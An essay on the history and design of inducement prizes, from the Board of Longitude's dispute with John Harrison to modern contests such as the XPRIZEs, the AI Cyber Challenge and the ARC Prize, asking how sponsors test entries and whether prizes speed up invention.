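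That was a good objection, and the Board had already found a better way to test whether another maker could reproduce H4. It hired the watchmaker Larcum Kendall, one of the six experts, to copy it. The Board paid Kendall in advance without requiring him to guarantee that his watch would keep time, which were much easier terms than Harrison's. Kendall finished the copy in 1769, and James Cook used it successfully on his second Pacific voyage. This showed that another maker could reproduce the watch, but Kendall was exceptionally skilled, and his copy cost £450.

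Harrison thought a division of labour would bring the price down to about £100 within a few years, and perhaps to £70 or £80 with a simpler mechanism. He asked to borrow H4 to test which expensive parts he could leave out. The Board refused, saying Kendall needed it.

### The Greenwich trial

Maskelyne tested H4 at the Royal Observatory from May 1766 to March 1767. In his report, *An account of the going of Mr John Harrison's watch*, which the Board published, he concluded that sailors could not rely on the watch to keep longitude within one degree over a six-week voyage. He did call it "a useful and valuable invention" when combined with lunar observations.

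The result depended heavily on how he treated the rate. Harrison had altered the watch after taking it apart, and it now gained nearly 20 seconds a day. In the six weeks from 6 July 1766 it gained 710 seconds. If a navigator had set out that day expecting it to gain r seconds a day, the error at the end of the voyage would have been

|710 − 42r| seconds

| Expected daily gain | Where the figure comes from | Error in time | Error in minutes of arc |
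|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No correction for rate | 710 seconds | 178 |
| 16.9 seconds | Average over the same six weeks | 0 seconds | 0 |
| 18.5 seconds | Middle of the range the Harrisons said they had told friends | 67 seconds | 17 |
| 20 seconds | Roughly what Maskelyne saw at the start | 130 seconds | 33 |

Depending on the rate used to correct the watch, the same six weeks could thus count as a failure by almost three degrees or as a perfect score. Harrison complained that Maskelyne had judged the first six weeks with no correction, which was unfair to a watch known to gain time. But the figure Harrison preferred, 16.9 seconds, was an average that nobody could have known on 6 July. Maskelyne judged each later period against the one before it, which is closer to what a navigator would have to do. The watch would have met the top standard with a rate of 18.5 seconds and narrowly missed it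 with a rate of 20. The Board could have avoided much of the argument by getting both sides to agree on a rate before the trial.

Temperature was another point of dispute. The watch ran irregularly in frost, and Harrison replied that he had never claimed it would work below freezing, a temperature he believed did not occur between a ship's decks. He also objected that the watch sat in a glass-topped box at a south-east window while the thermometer was in a shaded part of the room, so the box could have been much hotter than the record showed.

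Harrison also accused Maskelyne, without giving details, of having a financial interest in the lunar method. He questioned the security of the trial too. Officers from Greenwich Hospital held one of the two keys to the box, but he wrote that some were so infirm that they could hardly climb the hill, and that a bent nail would open the locks. Maskelyne alone controlled the clock he compared the watch with.

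None of this proves that Maskelyne cheated. Works in Progress portrays him as a hard-working scientist who wanted more data. But the Board gave the trial to a man who had spent years promoting the competing method, sat on the Board, and could make choices about rates and temperatures that affected the result. Even an honest verdict from him was unlikely to persuade Harrison. Historians also have to be careful with the Board's minutes, which often rest on Maskelyne's notes, as Alexi Baker explains in the Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*.

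Harrison gave up on the Board and appealed to Parliament and the King. George III took his side and oversaw a separate trial, and in 1773 Parliament voted Harrison £8,750. He received £22,000 over 35 years, according to one description of the 1774 Act on the bookselling site AbeBooks. That is more than the top prize, though it includes the money he had spent on research. The 1774 Act repealed the earlier laws and halved the rewards for later inventors.

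### Was Harrison wronged?

Most people know the story from Dava Sobel's best-seller *Longitude* (1995), in which Harrison is a lone genius and Maskelyne a scheming rival. Historians of the Board have objected to both portraits. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Board only became a standing institution in the 1760s, largely because of the disputes over H4 and the rival schemes. Until then the commissioners had met irregularly. They began to meet regularly and keep better records as they tried to defend their decisions about money. They also turned to legislation to force a settlement, while the Harrisons lobbied and published pamphlets.

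*How John Harrison invented the first portable precision timekeeper* (2020) defends Harrison, arguing that Parliament wanted to find out whether anyone could solve the problem at all, and could easily have required copies in 1714 if it had wanted them. The commissioners had encouraged Harrison for decades to work towards the original terms. Later Acts could have paid for cheaper versions, and the Board did later fund watchmakers who simplified his design. Harrison similarly argued in his pamphlet that the Act had no reason to specify a trial if the Board could order whatever trials it liked.

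Bennett thinks the Board had a duty to ask whether the method would be useful in practice. Paying £20,000 for something that nobody else could make would have been a very public failure. In the eighteenth century, "discover" could mean to reveal as well as to find, which also gives some support to the demand that Harrison explain his watch. Works in Progress argues that Parliament wanted to bring inventors' secrets into the open.

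Harrison had the better claim to the money, since he had passed the only test in the Act and, if his account is right, the Board's president had assured him that this would be enough. But the Board was right that the navy did not yet have what it needed. It could have paid Harrison and offered a second prize for affordable copies. Instead, it added conditions to the first prize after he had met the original ones. Gallini and Scotchmer warn of this risk of non-payment.

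Historians also disagree about how much later watchmakers owed to H4. Bennett says the successful marine chronometer was quite different from Harrison's watch, and credits independent advances in France and the English makers John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw. The defence of Harrison is that H4 contained several essential parts from which others developed their designs. Parliament's test covered accuracy but not price, and ships took up chronometers slowly because of the cost. Wider use came only in the early 1800s, after makers had simplified them.

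### Whether the prize drew in inventors

It is less clear that the £20,000 prize led to the development of either method. Works in Progress argues that the headline prize did little and that the Board succeeded as a grant-maker. By its account, the commissioners rejected over a hundred poor proposals one by one in the 23 years before they first met. Spain, France and the Dutch Republic had earlier offered longitude prizes without success. Mayer was born nine years after the Act and sent his tables to Britain only after his friends urged him to.

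However, the 23-year gap makes the period look less active than it was. According to the Cambridge Digital Library, individual commissioners and the navy oversaw much relevant work before 1737, including sea trials, and paid for it from other funds. Harrison also came to London seeking support and the rewards. He might have built better clocks anyway, but a clockmaker in rural Lincolnshire seems unlikely to have spent over thirty years on clocks for ships without some prospect of payment.

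In *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, Burton and Nicholas (2017) use a new dataset of marine chronometer inventors to argue that the prize encouraged key inventors to enter and that the Board's progress payments helped them invest in research. An earlier draft, Nicholas (2015), is more cautious about the payments and reports that their timing had no systematic effect on entry or patents. These findings are compatible, because a large reward can attract people even if the date of each grant makes little difference, and grants can keep someone like Harrison at work without attracting anyone new. But we can't tell from either finding how many of these inventors would have worked on chronometers without the Act.

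Burton and Nicholas have more direct evidence on patents. The Act did not stop inventors from patenting, and chronometer makers often did. Burton and Nicholas argue that this promoted disclosure, since a patent requires a description of the invention. Harrison feared that disclosure would cost him his remaining rewards, whereas a patent holder could publish and still charge for copies. Patenting increased further after Parliament abolished the Board in 1828, as makers kept refining the chronometer. The prize and the grants had helped pay for a watch that worked, and patents gave later makers a reason to improve it and explain their improvements.

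## Which modern prizes produced working measuring instruments?

At least three modern prizes have produced working measuring or detecting instruments: ocean sensors, a rapid test for urinary infections, and software that finds faults in other software. The Qualcomm Tricorder XPRIZE paid for medical devices that fell short of its specification, and the Archon Genomics XPRIZE closed before its contest began. XPRIZE Wildfire announced its awards in September 2026, too recently to know whether fire services will rely on the results. The XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit, organized four of these six prizes.

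| Prize | Purse and dates | Specification | Test | Result | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archon Genomics XPRIZE | $10 million, 2006–2013 | Sequence 100 human genomes in 30 days, for $1,000 each, with at most one error per million bases (2011 rules) | A 30-day contest using DNA from centenarians | Cancelled two weeks before the start | Cell lines and a protocol for checking sequences |
| Qualcomm Tricorder XPRIZE | $10 million, 2012–2017 | A portable device that diagnoses 13 conditions and that consumers can use alone | Diagnostic benchmarks and user trials | Nobody met the full specification; the top two teams received $2.6 million and $1 million | Further clinical testing |
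| Wendy Schmidt Ocean Health XPRIZE | $2 million, 2013–2015 | Accurate or affordable sensors for the acidity of seawater | Laboratory, coastal and deep-sea trials | One company won both first prizes | The company sells the cheaper design to researchers |
| Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance | £8 million, 2014–2024 | A quick, accurate and affordable test to guide the use of antibiotics | Expert panel reviewed evidence on performance | A test for urinary infections won | A commercial product whose spread depends on health services |
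| AI Cyber Challenge | $22.5 million in semifinal and final awards, 2023–2025 | Software that finds and repairs faults without human help | 63 planted flaws in real programs | Teams found 54 and repaired 43 | Free to use, but costly and awkward to run |
| XPRIZE Wildfire, space-based track | $11 million across two tracks, 2023–2026 | Find every fire in a very large area within a minute and report details within ten | Detection of real fires from space | Awards announced on 23 September 2026 | Too early to tell |

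### Something to check the instrument against

The ocean sensors and the infection test did something experts could already do, but faster or more cheaply. So judges could compare each entry with a slower or more expensive method they trusted.

XPRIZE launched the Ocean Health prize because only a few institutions could afford to measure ocean acidity. The measurement has to be very precise. Acidity is expressed as pH, a logarithmic scale on which a change of 0.001 is a change of only 0.23% in the concentration of hydrogen ions. The pH of the ocean surface has been falling by roughly 0.002 a year, so a sensor that drifts by 0.01 could mask five years of change or show that much change when there was none.

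NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, supplied the reference measurements. According to its *Wendy Schmidt Ocean Health XPRIZE*, a validation team of scientists who had measured seawater pH for decades made the official measurements. The organisers first tested the sensors' accuracy, precision and stability for three months in a laboratory pool. The best sensors then spent February 2015 at the Seattle Aquarium, in a tank filled with water from the adjoining bay. Finally, the five sensors still competing for the accuracy award were lowered nine times off Hawaii, to depths of up to 3,000 metres.

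A separate panel of judges compared the sensors' readings with the validation team's. Maskelyne, by contrast, both controlled the reference clock and wrote the verdict when he tested Harrison's watch. The Ocean Health contest still had a possible conflict of interest, because the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute hosted the laboratory trials and also belonged to Team DuraFET, which won $250,000 according to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. This is less worrying than Maskelyne's position because the institute did not supply the official measurements.

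The Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance, which the British charity Nesta named after the 1714 scheme, also had an accepted reference. Laboratories find out which antibiotic will work by growing a patient's bacteria in the presence of several drugs. This usually takes two or three days, so doctors often prescribe before they have the result. The winning instrument, the PA-100 from Sysmex Astrego, holds bacteria from a urine sample in tiny channels, exposes them to different antibiotics and detects whether they keep growing. It gives a result in about 45 minutes, and a laboratory can check that result by testing the same sample with the slower method.

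The Archon prize, for reading the complete DNA of 100 people, had no such reference. It asked for better sequences than any existing method could produce. Clifford Reid, who ran the sequencing company Complete Genomics, pointed out that the only technologies able to judge the contest were the ones competing in it. A human genome has about three billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, so at one error per million an entry could contain about 3,000 mistakes. The judges would have had to find them using methods that made more mistakes than that. If their sequence disagreed with an entry, they could not have assumed that the entry was wrong.

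XPRIZE responded by developing a separate protocol for judging the quality of a sequence. In HuffPost's *Outpaced by Innovation*, Peter Diamandis, the foundation's head, called it the industry's first analytical tool for this purpose. The organisers had to build a measuring instrument before they could hold a contest for one, and a sponsor of interpretability tools may well have to do the same.

The Tricorder prize, named after a handheld scanner in *Star Trek*, required a device that could diagnose patients at least as well as a panel of qualified doctors. This standard works well for diabetes, which a blood test can confirm, but less well for conditions that doctors diagnose by judgement and sometimes disagree about. The organisers also needed a good reference diagnosis for each of the 13 conditions.

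To test satellites that detect wildfires, organisers can create part of the reference data themselves by lighting controlled fires at recorded times and places, then checking which ones a system misses. To count false alarms, they also need to know what else was burning in the search area, including farmers' fires and industrial flares.

### What the AI Cyber Challenge measured

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge created their own ground truth by planting flaws in real software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest for systems that use language models, alongside older methods, to find and repair security faults without human involvement. Zhang, Park and colleagues, who wrote *SoK* (2026), had access to the competition database and the code of all seven finalists. The scored part of the final used 48 challenges, which were based on 24 open-source projects and contained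 63 planted flaws. The organisers modelled most of these flaws on past faults but wrote them afresh, so that a language model could not have learned the answers in training.

A system proved that it had found a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. The organisers could check the claim in moments by running that input, even if the claim had taken days to develop. They tested each repair by rebuilding the program, running the inputs that had triggered the flaw and checking that the program's normal functions still worked. In the semifinal, a team could earn credit for a repair only if it had also found an input that triggered the flaw. This disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested repairs against the triggering inputs found by every team.

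A repair earned up to six points and a proof of a flaw up to two, because a repair saves a developer more work. Early submissions earned more than late ones, and mistakes reduced a team's score. The reductions that Zhang and colleagues report fit the multiplier

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of a team's submissions on a challenge that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing. At 50% it lost 6% of its points on that challenge, and at 40% it lost 13%. This is lenient for a detection tool, since a developer might soon stop reading reports if half of them were wrong. It still changed the ranking. Only 32% of the repairs submitted by one team, Theori, were correct, and the penalty dropped it from second place to third.

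Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 68% is a share of all the planted flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of those the teams identified, which would be 80%. These figures combine the results of seven systems, so a single system would probably find fewer flaws.

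The systems also found real faults that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects, 12 of which the systems had repaired. This is good evidence that the tools could do more than find planted flaws. Their detection rate for real faults is unknown, because nobody knows how many they missed. The planted flaws do provide a rate, but only for the kinds of flaw the organisers chose. The two results are therefore more useful together, and in a contest that planted hidden behaviours in AI models, entrants could look for unplanned ones too.

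The scores were a poorer guide to which team had the best methods. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to system stability. One challenge, based on the network analysis program Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably caused the failures after which Trail of Bits and Theori scored little. Another team's system ran out of memory and mainly produced more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw.

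Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the challenges were by running standard methods on them in the lab. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs until it breaks, found 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model. When given an input that triggered each flaw, a simple AI agent repaired 31 and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, repaired 33. A system that had applied these methods reliably throughout the final could have finished in the top three. The contest rewarded dependable engineering at least as much as new ideas. That isn't necessarily a fault, because users need dependable tools, but a sponsor who wanted a scientific advance could easily misread the results.

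The automatic checks in the same experiment passed many wrong repairs. Two experts reviewed the laboratory repairs that had passed every automatic test and found that 38% of those from Claude Code and 46% of those from the simple agent were wrong. Some suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, while others changed how the program behaved in ways the tests did not cover. One repair altered the colours at the edges of images. Even the two highest-scoring finalists got about 16% and 21% of their repairs wrong.

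### Fixed targets and moving ones

The Ocean Health prize was for sensors that measure seawater pH, which meant the same thing in 2015 as it had in 2013, and no company was about to make the contest pointless. The prize also ranked its entrants instead of setting a threshold. NOPP, a US partnership for ocean research, describes two $1 million purses, each split into a first prize of $750,000 and a second prize of $250,000. One was for the most accurate, stable and precise sensors, and the other was for sensors that also had to be cheap and easy to use. A contest that ranks its entrants can't become too easy while it is running, although the sponsor may have to pay for a disappointing winner.

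The Archon prize set a fixed goal in a fast-changing field. When it launched in 2006, entrants had to sequence 100 genomes in ten days, for no more than $10,000 each, with less than one error per 100,000 bases. Chad Nusbaum of the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre, said in The Scientist's *Who Wants the X Prize* that this was "far beyond what anyone has done at any price". The Human Genome Project's error rate was about one per 10,000 bases.

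Davies (2011), in *Archon Genomics X Prize Revamps Rules Prior to 2013 Kick Off*, reports that only eight organisations registered in the first few years. Some observers blamed the ten-day limit and the requirement to work out which of a person's paired chromosomes carried each variant. In October 2011, XPRIZE extended the time limit to 30 days but cut the permitted cost to $1,000 a genome and the permitted error rate to one in a million. If nobody met the whole standard, the winners for accuracy, completeness and chromosome assignment would share the prize money.

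XPRIZE cancelled the contest on 22 August 2013, two weeks before it was due to start. Only two teams had registered under the new rules. Diamandis wrote that companies could by then sequence a genome for less than $5,000 in a few days, and that costs were falling "independent of our competition". No team had yet signed a formal agreement, so the foundation could return the $10 million to the donors.

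XPRIZE now says that the industry had exceeded the prize's benchmarks by 2013, but its description combines the old $10,000 price limit with the new limits on time and errors. Companies had beaten the original price limit, but their price of $5,000 was still five times the 2011 limit of $1,000. In late 2015, a high-quality draft genome still cost almost $1,500. Accuracy was also still a problem. Craig Venter, the genome scientist who co-chaired the prize, told Scientific American before the cancellation that sequencing had to become "far more accurate" to change medicine as he had hoped.

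So the industry's progress had made only part of the prize unnecessary. Customers wanted cheap genomes, and companies competed to supply them without XPRIZE's encouragement. They were slower to deliver the accuracy that Venter wanted, and a prize for accuracy alone might still have been useful in 2013. The fallback awards could have served that purpose, but XPRIZE cancelled those too. George Church, the Harvard geneticist whose institute had registered one of the two teams, publicly debated the cancellation with Diamandis the following year.

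Entrants may lose a good deal of money when a prize is cancelled, while the donor loses little. The 2011 rules gave teams about 14 months to prepare for a start in January 2013, which XPRIZE later postponed to September. A team that had built equipment for the contest would have lost its investment, even though the sponsor had acted within its rights. Harrison had at least received advances while the Board changed its mind. A sponsor in a fast-moving field could reduce this risk by promising registered teams a smaller payment if it withdraws the prize, or by running a short contest.

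The AI Cyber Challenge lasted two years in a field that was moving at least as fast as genome sequencing. Its organisers used the semifinal to find faults in the design rather than trying to write perfect rules at the start. They then changed the scoring and the software that teams had to work with, and ran three unscored practice rounds before the final. These changes did teams less harm than the changes to the Archon prize, because DARPA had already paid the finalists for reaching the final. A sponsor using this approach still has to finish before the task becomes trivial. The share of planted flaws that teams found rose from 37% to 86% in a year, so the same flaws would probably not have separated the best teams for much longer.

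The Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance stayed relevant for the ten years it was open because its goal mattered to doctors and no other development made that goal unnecessary. A contest's length therefore matters less than whether someone else is likely to meet or bypass the goal before the contest ends.

### Paying for the tests

A fair test can take up a large part of a sponsor's budget, and the Ocean Health organisers reduced the cost by testing sensors together. All the sensors in the coastal trial sat in one purpose-built tank, and a single frame carried the finalists' sensors into the deep ocean. The sensors in each trial received the same water at the same moment, which made the comparison fairer and reduced the number of reference measurements needed. The early rounds were cheaper than a voyage and reduced the number of sensors that had to go to sea.

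The AI Cyber Challenge cost more, but computers did most of the work. Each of the seven finalists had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, a total budget of $945,000. No team used its full allowance. In the laboratory study, the language models behind Claude Code's repairs cost about $120, and the expert review took one person a week. When a tool's output needs human judgement, reviewers will probably cost sponsors more than computing.

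Medical devices are much harder to test cheaply because the organisers need patients. If a device correctly identifies 27 out of 30 people who have a condition, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%, so the device could be excellent or mediocre. Even an estimate this imprecise would require 390 patients for 13 conditions, plus healthy volunteers to measure false alarms. The organisers would need to repeat most of this for each device, since tired or sick people cannot try dozens of them.

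More than 300 teams joined the Tricorder contest, and only those with the highest scores for consumer experience could win overall. Both finalists exceeded the requirements for user experience and "nearly met" those for diagnosis, according to MPO's *Winners Announced for Qualcomm Tricorder XPRIZE* (2017). Qualcomm (2017), the chipmaker whose foundation paid for the prize, instead wrote that the teams' "combined efforts" had exceeded the benchmarks for diagnosis. Both statements could be true if the two devices were good at diagnosing different conditions, but a patient who buys one device doesn't benefit from the strengths of the other.

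XPRIZE sensibly gave reduced awards to two teams that had made real progress but had not met the standard. Final Frontier Medical Devices, a team led by an emergency doctor and his brother, received $2.6 million, and a Taiwanese team received $1 million (XPRIZE, 2017). The full first prize would have been $7 million, so the reduced awards left money for further testing.

### Whether anyone used the winners

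NOAA's *Wendy Schmidt Ocean Health XPRIZE Winners Announced* (2015) reports that Sunburst Sensors, a small company in Montana, won both first prizes in the Ocean Health contest, with a different design for each. The company later wrote on XPRIZE's website that it had turned the affordable design into a product, the iSAMI-pH, which many researchers use. It did not mention a product based on the design that won the accuracy award. This is not very surprising, because cheap sensors for surface water have more potential buyers than instruments that survive at 3,000 metres.

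Ocean pH sensors already had customers. In a presentation, Sunburst Sensors lists NOAA, NASA and several oceanographic institutes as buyers of its instruments. One of the two NOAA laboratories on the list had scientists on the validation team, so at least one customer had seen first-hand how well the sensors worked. XPRIZE says the market for ocean pH sensors grew fivefold after the prize, but interest in ocean acidification was growing anyway, so it is unclear how much of that growth the prize caused.

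The Tricorder devices were harder to bring to patients because medical regulators would want clinical evidence and neither device had met the contest's own standard. Comstock's *The Qualcomm Tricorder X Prize has its winner* describes plans to help the two winners and five other finalists bring their devices to market. XPRIZE highlights $5.3 million invested in clinical testing after the prize, 34 conditions that the winning device could diagnose, and 38 countries represented among the entrants, but it doesn't include sales or patients among these results. The contest encouraged people to build impressive prototypes, but there is only weak evidence that it produced a useful medical instrument.

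The PA-100 infection test had a better start because a large diagnostics company backed it. But a common course of antibiotics is cheap, so a clinic that pays for the test may spend more than it saves, while much of the benefit goes to future patients whose infections remain treatable. A health service that cares about those patients has a reason to pay for the test even when an individual clinic does not. The prize rewarded the inventor for a working test but could not give clinics a financial reason to use it.

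DARPA tried to address adoption through the rules. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's account of its winning entry, explains that finalists had to release their systems as open-source software. Four systems were available on the day of the results. DARPA and a US health research agency also added $1.4 million for using the technology in critical infrastructure. According to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025), teams could receive this money only if they showed that they had deployed their systems there. This condition is useful because the sponsor pays for evidence of use as well as test performance.

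Free software still takes money and time to run. DARPA gave teams generous budgets so that a shortage of computing would not hold back their ideas, but those budgets later became an obstacle to adoption. The finalists had designed their systems for clusters of cloud computers, whereas many open-source developers work alone and need something that fits on one machine. Zhang and colleagues also found that software projects would have to set up access to language models and agree on how to pass reports between tools. They recommend that future contests include a track with limited resources and involve the eventual users in planning.

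The AI Cyber Challenge also shows how a sponsor can combine prizes with earlier funding. DARPA awarded $2 million to each of the seven teams that advanced from the 2024 semifinal, a total of $14 million, compared with $8.5 million for the top three in the final (DARPA, 2024). Most of the money therefore went to teams before the final, which helped them pay engineers for another year. An interpretability group without savings could enter a contest like this more easily than a contest that paid only the overall winner.

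The space-based wildfire systems will need continuing customers more than any of the other instruments. A researcher can buy one pH sensor and use it for years, but a fire service needs satellites watching every season and operators who answer when an alert looks wrong. XPRIZE (2026) announced the awards after a contest lasting more than three years. One of the sponsors, the Californian utility PG&E, has an interest in earlier warnings because its power lines have started destructive fires. A contract from a utility or a fire agency would be better evidence of success than the award.

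## Do prizes bring inventions forward or reward what was coming anyway?

Researchers have good evidence that prizes attract entrants and some evidence that they increase invention, but hardly any on how much sooner inventions arrive because of them. Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, says the main difficulty is estimating how innovation would have evolved without the prize, and calls the evidence base "very small". Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that reviewed the field, also found little quantitative evidence, although the money offered in large prizes has grown exponentially since 1970. Even Challenge Works, whose business is running prizes, wrote in July 2026 that systematic evidence on their causal impact was "still emerging", partly because sponsors tailor each prize to its problem, which makes prizes hard to compare.

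### Why success stories mislead

Suppose sponsors offer 100 prizes that have no effect, and inventors solve 30 of the problems within ten years for other reasons. People will tend to remember the prizes for those 30, so a historian who studies only famous prizes will find that an invention followed every one.

Failed prizes are easy to overlook. In 1852 the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered £1,000 for a fertiliser that was as good as Peruvian guano and sold for about £5 a ton. Nesta records that nobody won. Few people have heard of this prize, but Lindbergh and Harrison are standard examples in arguments for prizes.

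Some of the famous stories are also unreliable. Economists often cite the French government's purchase of Louis Daguerre's photography patent in 1839, and Williams repeats the example from an earlier paper. Khan (2015) points out in *Inventing Prizes* that Daguerre never had a French patent and had lobbied the government for support. Khan calls this and several other often-cited cases, including the longitude prize, "historically inaccurate and potentially misleading".

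Even an accurate account of a winner can mislead readers about whether the prize caused the invention. If a team had won the Archon contest in 2013, people might well have credited the prize with making genome sequencing cheap, although companies were already doing that without it.

### What a fair comparison needs

Ideally, a sponsor would list 40 problems of similar difficulty, offer prizes for 20 chosen at random, and record how long each problem took to solve. Random selection would make the two groups, on average, equally close to a solution at the start. Williams recommends field experiments, which government agencies could run.

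Such an experiment would have to be large. With 40 problems, all eventually solved, the average waits in the two groups could easily differ by a factor of 1.9 by chance, even if prizes had no effect. This assumes that each problem has a constant chance of being solved each year, as in the waiting-time model for competing teams. An experiment of this size would therefore usually fail to detect the effect of a prize that shortened the wait by a third.

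When prizes aren't assigned at random, researchers have to estimate their effect by comparing the prize field with a similar field that had no prize. Suppose patents rise from 20 to 36 a year in the prize field and from 20 to 30 in the other. The prize field gained six more patents than the other field, so the estimated effect is six patents a year. That estimate is too high if the prize drew inventors away from the other field. If three of the 36 patents would otherwise have been in the other field, each field would have had 33 without the prize, and the prize added none to the total.

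The comparison field should have been advancing at the same pace as the prize field beforehand, and the prize should not affect the people working in it. The sponsor should also have chosen between the two fields for reasons unrelated to how close either was to a breakthrough.

Case studies of single prizes have no comparison group. *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) examines the Progressive Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for a highly efficient vehicle, and compares its objectives, design and performance with economic theory. The study covers practical matters such as qualification rules and how a sponsor governs the award, but it cannot show whether efficient cars arrived sooner because of the prize. Luciano Kay's case studies of aerospace prizes, including the Ansari X Prize, have the same limitation, though they help explain why teams enter.

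### A century of farm machinery

The society that wanted a substitute for guano also ran annual contests for farm machines, which provide much better data. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) covers the contests from 1839 to 1939, when 15,032 inventions competed and the Society made 1,986 awards. The records include the losers, which avoids the bias of studying only winners. The Society normally announced its prizes a year before each show, and its engineers tested the entries, for example by measuring the force needed to pull each plough and running reaping machines on working farms at harvest time.

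Brunt and colleagues matched the entries with British patents. Inventors had patented about a fifth of the entries, most often in the year of the show. They then checked whether patents in a category rose when the Society gave prizes for it. They also counted the patents whose owners paid to renew them, since owners are more likely to let a worthless patent lapse. They found that prizes had large effects on the number of entries and smaller but statistically significant effects on patents.

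From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its prizes through a fixed three-year cycle: tools for tillage and drainage one year, machines for cultivating and harvesting crops the next, and machines for preparing crops and animal feed the year after. This makes it less likely that the Society was choosing fields that were already advancing quickly, since inventors' progress is unlikely to have followed the same cycle by coincidence. The effects of cash prizes and gold medals were even larger in this period.

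The prizes also do not seem to have simply moved inventors from one field to another. Inventors who appear repeatedly in the records were not significantly more likely to switch category when the Society announced a prize. Patents rose even among agricultural inventors who never entered the contests. Brunt and colleagues suggest that these inventors learned from the prizes which problems were important.

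The fixed cycle also makes it harder to tell whether prizes sped up invention, because an inventor who finished a plough just after the plough trials had a reason to wait for the next ones before patenting it. The hypothetical figures below illustrate the problem.

| Plough patents | First year | Second year | Prize year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prizes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Prize leads to more inventions | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
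| Inventors wait for the prize year | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 |

Patents could jump in a prize year because the prize prompted new inventions or because inventors delayed existing ones until then. In 1868 the Society's own journal complained that it might have to wait two years to announce an improvement because it was not that machine's turn for a prize. But patents also rose among people who never entered, which counts against delay as the explanation, since they had less reason to wait for a show. The data are therefore fairly good evidence that the prizes increased invention, but weaker evidence that they made particular machines arrive sooner.

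In at least one case, the Society offered a prize for something that already existed. In 1876 its representative saw Cyrus McCormick's harvesting machines in Philadelphia and noted that they could bind cut grain automatically. The Society then offered a gold medal for such a machine at its 1877 show, but the judges thought no entry, including McCormick's, worked well enough. McCormick won the medal a year later with an improved version. The prize may have sped up those improvements, but it did not lead to the original invention.

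### Medals, money and patents

Brunt and colleagues conclude that medals mattered more than money. The gold medal had the largest effect on both entries and patents, while the average cash award covered only about a third of the price of one machine. A medal was valuable advertising because farmers knew the Society had tested the winner. The tests were expensive, costing about £2,000 a year by 1878. Established manufacturers complained in 1855 that the prizes were "an undue stimulus to competition", which suggests the contests were helping newcomers.

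The result for gold medals is based on few cases, since the Society announced only 16 and awarded 13. It may also have reserved them for problems that looked ready to be solved. The fixed cycle determined when each category came up, but the Society could still have chosen such problems within a category.

Khan's research is less favourable to prestige as an incentive. For *Prestige and Profit*, Khan matched patent records with several thousand medals and cash prizes that the Royal Society of Arts in London offered between 1750 and 1850. Inventors whose work was valuable in the marketplace typically patented it and ignored the prizes.

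The two societies' rules may explain much of this disagreement. The Society of Arts at first refused to give prizes for patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent. The agricultural society allowed both, and a medal could increase a patent holder's sales. Its winners may have wanted the medal largely because it led to money. Kay similarly found that teams in aerospace contests had many motives besides the prize money, including the commercial value of the technology.

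### The ARC Prize, 2024 to 2026

In the ARC Prize, contestants build AI systems to solve visual puzzles devised by the researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle consists of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule and apply it. An entry gets two attempts at each answer, and a computer checks for an exact match. The contest is a useful case because AI companies were working on the same puzzles outside it. Entries have to run offline and within a computing limit, so they cannot call commercial models such as GPT or Claude.

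| Year | Puzzles | Money for reaching 85% | Best contest score | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | $600,000 | Below 85% | About as many as in 2025 |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | $700,000 | 24.0% | 1,455 |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | $150,000 | 91.25% | 8,466, including a second contest |

Nobody reached the 85% target in 2024, when the contest used an earlier, easier set of puzzles, or in 2025, when the second-best team scored only 16.5%. The organisers released the next results on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%.

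Much less money depended on the target by then. In 2025, when no team reached it, ARC Prize had promised $700,000 to be shared by up to five teams that did. Under the 2026 terms, in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, ARC Prize set aside $150,000 for the first eligible solution to reach 85%, $275,000 for the top scores and $275,000 for the best written account of a solution. The four teams shared the $150,000, and the rules give the organisers complete discretion over awards. An increase in the reward for reaching 85% therefore cannot explain the success, although the other awards still gave contestants good reasons to aim for a high score.

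General progress in AI is a more likely explanation. IntuitionLabs reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and that its successor, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 52.9%. That gain of 35.3 percentage points is larger than the total score of that year's contest winner.

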